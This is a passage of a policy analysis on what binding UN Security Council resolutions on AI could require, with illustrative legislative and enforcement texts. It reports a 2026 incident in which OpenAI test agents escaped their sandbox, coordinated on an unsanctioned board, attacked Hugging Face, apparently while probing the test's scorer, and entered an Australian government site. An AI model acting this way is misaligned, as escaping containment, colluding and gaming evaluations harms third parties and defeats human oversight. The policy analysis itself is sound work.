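The channel between Washington and Beijing meets part of what the four briefers had requested two days earlier, though the two governments had been working on it before the Council met. It was also much quicker than a resolution could have been, because only they had to agree. But it does not cover other countries. Australia, for example, had just learned that an American company's agent had entered one of its government websites, and the channel gives Australia no right to a warning. The two governments, which have the most advanced AI industries, can also now say that they are already dealing with the problem.

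Still, the agreement shows that the United States will accept some international arrangements. It took on a duty to talk to its main rival about incidents while refusing anything that looked like a global regulator. A proposal on AI incidents would therefore have a better chance in the Council than one on the pace of development or the licensing of models, although a binding decision would go much further than a bilateral promise to talk.

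### The debate of 24 November and the vote the next day

Latvia, an elected member, held the Council presidency in November 2026. Its president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate on 24 November on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The debate, which ran into a second day, covered drones and disinformation as well as AI, so it was less focused than the French meeting.

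According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and eventually a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He said the companies that build these systems must be accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He also told members that the Council had a special duty to keep competition over new technology from destabilising peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bore the greatest responsibility.

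His requests on autonomous weapons had become less ambitious. In 2024 he had asked for prohibitions and restrictions by 2026, and in 2025 he had hoped to conclude a binding instrument within a year. In late 2026, his third consecutive year of appeals in the Council chamber, formal negotiations had still not begun, and he called on governments to start them.

Other speakers mostly agreed on principles. India, which was not a Council member, wanted technology in conflicts to be "human-centric", to respect sovereignty and to follow international law. It called possible misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors a matter of grave concern (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)). This was close to the argument for Resolution 1540 that India had found troublesome in 2004. Saudi Arabia asked for disclosure of what AI systems can do, where they fail and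 what risks they carry (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*). Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was now under 24 hours. No account of the debate mentions an adopted text.

The General Assembly had been less divided over AI than the Security Council, and adopted its first resolution on the subject without a vote in March 2024. But on 25 November 2026 its Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance that Russia had introduced. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI for development and supported the scientific panel and the dialogue.

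Many of the objections concerned procedure. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Ireland, speaking for the European Union, accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its talks had properly begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also complained mainly about procedure. Britain said the vote proved the text lacked consensus, and the United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted yes but wanted the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue respected, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next dialogue.

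The draft would bind nobody even if the full Assembly adopted it, so the vote is mainly evidence of states' attitudes. More states voted no or abstained than voted yes, even though the text created no duties and dealt with the least contentious part of the subject. Russia's sponsorship also fits the position it has taken in the Council. It doubts the Council's role in AI but will promote a UN role in forums where every state has a vote and nothing is binding.

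### Whether anyone has tabled a binding draft

No Council member appears to have introduced a binding resolution on AI by the end of November 2026. The published accounts of the six events mention no draft, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) describes debates, statements and warnings but no resolution. A draft could still exist, because sponsors often work in private first, as the permanent members did for months on Resolution 1540.

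The absence of a draft is also not unusual, since the Council first voted on a climate change draft fourteen years after its first debate on the subject. Sponsors have little reason to hurry when they expect a veto, and the United States and Russia had both already stated objections on AI.

According to the study, a new subsidiary body or a separate agenda item on AI would require a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. This is right about a body with any real powers, but it overstates the difficulty of adding an agenda item, which is a procedural matter and cannot be vetoed. The reason to hesitate is political, since members that added the item over the objections of permanent members would need those same members' cooperation on any text that followed.

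The paper favors adapting the Council's existing tools. It recommends recurring briefings on AI, which Slovenia had asked for a year earlier, and attention to AI in the Council's work on particular countries. It also calls for expert panels to monitor violations involving AI and for Council members to clarify when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.

The study also argues that the debates are helping to form customary international law, because governments keep endorsing ideas such as "meaningful human control". The claim is plausible for weapons, where many governments have said much the same thing at every meeting, though custom also depends on what armed forces do. It is much weaker for duties on AI developers, because the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has told the Council two years running that it rejects global governance of AI.

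## What an emergency resolution on AI could require

The Security Council cannot order anything under Chapter VII until it finds a threat to the peace, and it has never made such a finding about AI. The Center on International Cooperation calls this question underdeveloped and lists it among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. It argues that the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, while much of the harm involving AI passes through private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe.

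### Two incidents under Article 39

This mismatch matters more for the Council's orders than for its finding of a threat. Article 39 does not require that anyone caused the threat. The Council found that the Ebola epidemic was a threat to the peace, although nobody had started it on purpose. But to order a remedy, the Council has to know which state can provide it.

The attack on Hugging Face would make a weak case for a finding. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning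 and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

The attack caused no known deaths, and both companies are headquartered in the United States, whose authorities could deal with it themselves. The Council has never made a finding under Article 39 about a cyberattack alone, not even after the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread to some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government website in June 2026 is more plausibly an international matter because, The Indian Express reports, the agent opened a foreign government's non-public files. But no published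 account describes serious damage.

The Council could instead base a finding on what these incidents reveal about future ones. It did this in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 to prevent a mass-casualty attack that nobody had yet carried out. Yoshua Bengio's speech to the Council in September 2026 supports this approach. He told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone.

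A finding of this kind would have to describe a class of events, such as loss of control over AI, and no agreed description of loss of control exists. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight plainly failed in July, but whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic is a matter of opinion. The study also found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

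An engineered pathogen would be a much easier case. Suppose a small group uses an AI system to engineer a virus and releases it at an airport, and thousands of people die in several countries. The Council has already declared the proliferation of biological weapons a threat to the peace, in Resolution 1540, and in 2001 it said the same of any act of international terrorism. The use of AI would therefore affect only what the Council ordered after finding such a threat. Establishing AI's role could take months, because investigators would need the developer's records to show that the group had used its system and learned anything from it.

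Delay and doubt of this kind could make the Council miss its chance to act. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House. They conclude that crises tend to produce lasting rules when nobody can deny the problem, the harm hits all the major powers equally, experts have established authority in the field and suitable institutions already exist. COVID-19 produced few such rules because governments disputed its origins and blamed each other. The same could happen with an engineered virus. If the group had used an American company's model, or a Chinese one that anyone can download, the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council, would be arguing over blame.

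### Whether Resolution 1540 already covers AI

The Council may already have some of the law it needs for the pathogen. Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that an autonomous AI system counts as a "means of delivery" under Resolution 1540 if someone designed it to deliver a weapon of mass destruction. The Council defined the term as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed for such use", so a drone built to spray nerve agent would qualify but a general-purpose chatbot would not. Punzi considers the exclusion of dual-use technology an important gap.

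In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini rejects even the narrow reading. She argues that AI improves delivery systems but is not one itself, and that states have never treated it as covered. She also argues that AI is not among the "related materials" that states must control, and that this term has always meant items such as precursors, toxins and specialised equipment.

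Both accounts leave out parts of the resolution that can apply to AI. Paragraph 2 requires states to ban non-state actors from making these weapons by any method, so a group that designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help commits an offence that every state should have created after 2004. The definition of related materials also includes technology on national control lists that could help someone design a weapon. A government that listed an AI model on these grounds would have to control its export under paragraph 3. In January 2025 the United States listed the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, but four months later it announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

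Resolution 1540 does not require governments to make AI developers test their models, restrict dangerous capabilities or report incidents. Punzi wants the Council to extend the resolution to AI and add guidelines. Nicolini compares this option with a new resolution on emerging technologies. She thinks an update would build on duties that states already understand and avoid the politics of drafting a new text, but might stretch the resolution beyond its purpose. A new resolution would fit the subject better but "could take years to negotiate".

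Amending an existing resolution differs less from adopting a new one than Nicolini suggests, because the Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another, which also needs nine votes and can be vetoed. An amendment would also reopen the bargains made in 2004 and give more work to a committee that already lacks experts and money.

The new resolution Nicolini proposes would go well beyond weapons of mass destruction. It would define AI-enabled weapons, set norms for human oversight and make states control access to cloud computing used to train AI. Her main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that may have attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human intervention, though this is disputed. Talmon's argument that the Council cannot forbid all states to possess a type of weapon would apply to any rule against states having such weapons.

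### A text for all states

The following legislative text is an illustration modelled on Resolution 1540, and no government has proposed it. After finding that non-state actors' use of AI to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is a threat to the peace, and acting under Chapter VII, the Council would decide that:

1. All states shall make it a crime for non-state actors to use an AI system to develop or acquire such weapons, or knowingly to supply an AI system for that purpose.
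2. All states shall require companies that develop AI models capable of giving significant help with such weapons to test for this before release, protect the models from theft and control who can use the dangerous capabilities.
3. All states shall require companies to report serious incidents, including the escape of an AI agent from its developer's control, to a national authority within 72 hours, and shall warn other affected states without delay.
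4. States shall report within 90 days to a committee, which shall publish a summary of incidents every six months.
5. These duties shall end after three years, or when a treaty on the subject enters into force, unless the Council decides to extend them.

Paragraph 1 would probably pass. It resembles the ban that Dario Amodei proposed to the Council in September, and it adds little to what Resolution 1540 already requires. The United States might even welcome it. According to Nicolini, the US plans to propose to the UN a system to verify the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

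The vote on paragraphs 2 and 3 is harder to predict. In September the United States objected mainly to a global regulator, which the text does not create, but the text would still oblige it to regulate its companies. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

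China would have a different difficulty with paragraph 2. Its developers publish the weights of many of their models, and a company cannot control who uses a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's experience partly supports the Chinese position. Its co-founder told the Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself in July because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Access controls strict enough to stop an attacker may also stop a defender, so paragraph 2 would need an exception for security work.

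The places where most leading developers work already have rules close to paragraph 3. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set them side by side:

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Reporting or response rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
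| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| European Union | Code of practice, voluntary but usable as proof of compliance with the binding AI Act | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| China | Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Four levels of severity, with measures for each stage of an emergency |

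The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the UN would hold the federal government responsible for compliance. The president's power to carry out Council decisions covers dealings with foreign countries, so it does not obviously extend to a test inside an American laboratory. The federal government could tell the committee that state laws in California and New York already did what was needed. But developers report under those laws to state governments, which have no duty to warn Australia or China. Congress would probably have to legislate, and it took nine months to create the terrorist financing offence that Resolution 1373 required, even though hardly anyone opposed it.

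The committee could check national laws with a matrix, as the 1540 Committee does, but even a complete matrix would not show whether anyone enforced them. Nicolini suggests software audits, oversight of access to cloud computing, and the submission of model cards, in which developers describe what a model can do. The committee could start collecting model cards at once because companies already publish many of them, but audits would require access that no UN body has.

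Incident reports would be the hardest to check, since companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail. In July the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A 72-hour deadline that ran from the end of the attack would have expired four days before OpenAI had anything to report. But a deadline that runs from the developer's discovery of the attack would favour companies that do little to detect attacks. The resolution would therefore work better if victims also had to report, so that the committee could compare two accounts.

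Few governments would openly refuse to carry out this text once the Council had adopted it. More would do little, as under Resolution 1540, and some would object to paragraph 2 as a way of keeping technology from them. In the November debate, India's ambassador raised both "technology denial" and the danger that new technology would deepen inequality, according to ETV Bharat. Negotiations would most likely keep paragraph 1 and the duty to warn other states as orders but turn the controls on developers into appeals, much as China reduced interdiction to "cooperative action" in 2004.

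### A text for named states

The second illustration is an enforcement text modelled on Resolution 687. After finding that certain training runs threaten the peace, and acting under Chapter VII, the Council would decide that:

1. States A and B shall ensure that companies on their territory halt, within seven days, any training run that uses more computing than the limit in an annex.
2. Within 15 days, A and B shall declare all data centres above a certain size, their owners, and the large training runs carried out there in the past year.
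3. Inspectors from a special commission shall have immediate access to those sites, their staff and their records of chips and power use, and may examine model weights only on site.
4. All other states shall prevent companies from moving the halted runs to their territory.
5. The halt shall end after 180 days unless the Council extends it, or earlier if the commission reports that the developers have met the safety conditions in the annex.

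The nearest published proposal is for a treaty-like agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. The coalition would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and verifying how owners use them, and would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that new development methods could weaken it and concede that the political will does not exist.

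In practice, A and B would be the United States and China, and either could veto the text because the Charter's abstention rule does not apply to Chapter VII. Even a smaller state that hosted a dangerous run might have a protector, which Iraq lacked in 1991. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in November in a declaration on securing AI supply chains.

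Domestic law would be a further obstacle, because no American statute clearly lets the president stop a company from training a model in its own data centre. A company given such an order would probably sue. Britain could try an order under its United Nations Act, but since 2010 its courts have required Parliament to authorise severe restrictions on rights explicitly. Chinese officials could probably stop a training run more quickly, although Zhang and colleagues find that China has concentrated on checking AI services before their release, and that its measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research are underdeveloped. Chatham House recommends that governments create contingency powers in advance, with defined triggers, to demand data quickly and temporarily restrict operations, all subject to judicial limits.

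Inspectors would have some advantages over their predecessors in Iraq. A data centre big enough to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a city, so its owner cannot easily hide it. UNSCOM accounted for Iraq's missiles because the Soviet Union handed over delivery records and serial numbers, and the few companies that make advanced AI chips could provide the same information. Martin and Kelly (2026) also say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

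But a chip that trains a new model can also run an existing one, and telling training from running would probably require access to the machines' records and perhaps to the software. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. They add that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. Negotiators would therefore drop paragraph 3 first, and without it compliance with the halt would have to be taken on trust.

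The developers may be less opposed than their governments. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A Council halt would solve that problem by stopping rivals too, but it would also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead.

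OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity tracks ability more closely than the amount of computing does, but an inspector would have to run the model to check it. Records of chips and electricity are cruder evidence but much easier to get.

The enforcement text would also do little if an AI system escaped human control, the emergency that many people fear most, because stopping new training does not shut down a system already running elsewhere. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. After an escape, governments would need the shutdown tools and rapid-response teams that Chatham House wants developers and AI safety institutes to prepare. The Council could at most order states to use them.

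### How long each text would take

The table estimates how long the Council would take to adopt each of the two texts, based on its past adoption times. The estimates rest on a few cases, all of them drafts that passed.

| Stage | Legislative text, after a mass-casualty attack | Legislative text, with no such shock | Enforcement text, after a US–China deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two to five weeks (17 days for Resolution 1373, 35 for Resolution 1566) | Seven months or more (218 days for Resolution 1540) | One to two weeks after the deal (6 days for Iran, 13 for Syria) |
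| First action | Eleven days for a British order, nine months for an American criminal law | Probably longer | Inspectors at work after four days in Syria, two months in Iraq |
| Wide compliance | Twenty-one months for all first reports, many years for the laws | About half of the possible measures after twelve years | Nine months to remove Syria's declared chemicals, years to settle what Iraq had |

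Inspectors started quickly in Syria because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already had trained staff. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit its staff, so the two months inspectors took to start in Iraq is the better guide. The companies could stop the training runs within hours, but proving that they had would take most of the time.

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber risk on 5 February 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026) and named its first "Critical" one on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). That step took 208 days, ten fewer than Resolution 1540 took from proposal to vote. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double five times in the twenty-one months that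 states needed to file their first reports under Resolution 1373.

### Drafting before the crisis

Governments can shorten only some of these stages in advance. Chatham House wants them to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis. Its example is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases, which was drafted years before governments adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The institute says the parties must settle a text's scope and main obligations beforehand, build it from modules they can match to the crisis, and use existing enforcement bodies where possible. It also suggests agreeing on "red lines" whose breach would activate set procedures, such as reporting threats when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon.

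Chatham House is mainly thinking of treaties, but Resolution 1373 shows that the method also works for the Council, since its drafters took the core of the resolution from the Financing Convention. There is no equivalent convention on AI to copy. The closest texts are US state laws on incident reporting, and paragraph 3 of the legislative text borrows New York's 72-hour deadline.

The other proposals would supply the parts of a resolution that are hardest to draft quickly. The Center on International Cooperation wants Council members to clarify how AI relates to Article 39, which would avoid an argument over whether there is a threat to the peace. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it, which an incident clause would need. They also ask governments to consider mandatory reporting and to track computing resources, both of which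 would help inspectors. Their advice is addressed to governments and developers, who could follow most of it without a Council vote.

If crossing a red line only leads to another Council vote, a permanent member can veto the response, as China and Russia did in 2022 after a North Korean missile launch met the condition in Resolution 2397. The Council could make the consequence automatic, as it did with snapback for Iran, but that only restored old sanctions.

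### Vetoes, expertise and resentment

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and both governments can veto any resolution that would bind those developers. Supporters of a Council role can answer that the two governments should make a deal before going to the Council, as the United States and Russia did over Syria's chemical weapons. The Council would then require the other 191 UN members not to host AI work that the two had stopped, which a bilateral deal could not do.

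The United States and China did not yet have much of a deal to bring to the Security Council. The warning system for AI incidents that they discussed in September was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's report on the supply chain declaration, and senior officials mostly had to contact each other directly. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed at Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Such a promise would also not cover commercial training runs.

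The Council also lacks expertise. The Center on International Cooperation lists the lack of structured access to technical advice first among its five gaps. As a small remedy, Latvia and Greece have created an Informal Expert Group on emerging threats, which is due to hold its first session in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. For an emergency, Chatham House favours the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together and have agreements with leading laboratories. It expects rapid-response teams to be most feasible among allies who trust each other. Allied teams would be quick, but they would repeat UNSCOM's dependence on Western intelligence services, and Iraq used that dependence to discredit the inspectors. China would have even more reason to object if allied experts asked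 to see its laboratories.

States without a seat would also resent another set of rules written by fifteen governments. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that, apart from member states' representatives, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke at the September meeting, and reports that many members warned the Council not to intrude on other UN bodies' work. Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said before her November presidency that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, which remained the General Assembly's task. In Business Today's *'Poorly managed AI poses existential risk'*, China's ambassador rejects a "petty us-versus-them clique" in technology, and he could easily say the same of a text drafted in Washington, London and Paris.

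An expiry date would answer part of this complaint, because states would be accepting an emergency measure rather than permanent legislation. The usual drawback is that any permanent member could veto a renewal, and the member whose companies found the rules most restrictive would gain the most from doing so. A three-year limit on the legislative text would give most governments time to pass a law and the Council time to see whether it works. A halt to training needs a much shorter limit, or neither Washington nor Beijing would consider it.

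The expiry date makes more sense if a treaty is under way to replace the resolution. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that he thought it too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. According to IPS Journal, Finland, Norway and more than twenty other countries have a more demanding plan, with risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Either could replace a Council resolution, but a treaty would bind the United States and China only if they joined it. If they stayed out, paragraph 5 of the legislative text would still end their duties when the treaty entered into force, so a careful drafter would have that clause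 apply only once the leading AI states had ratified.
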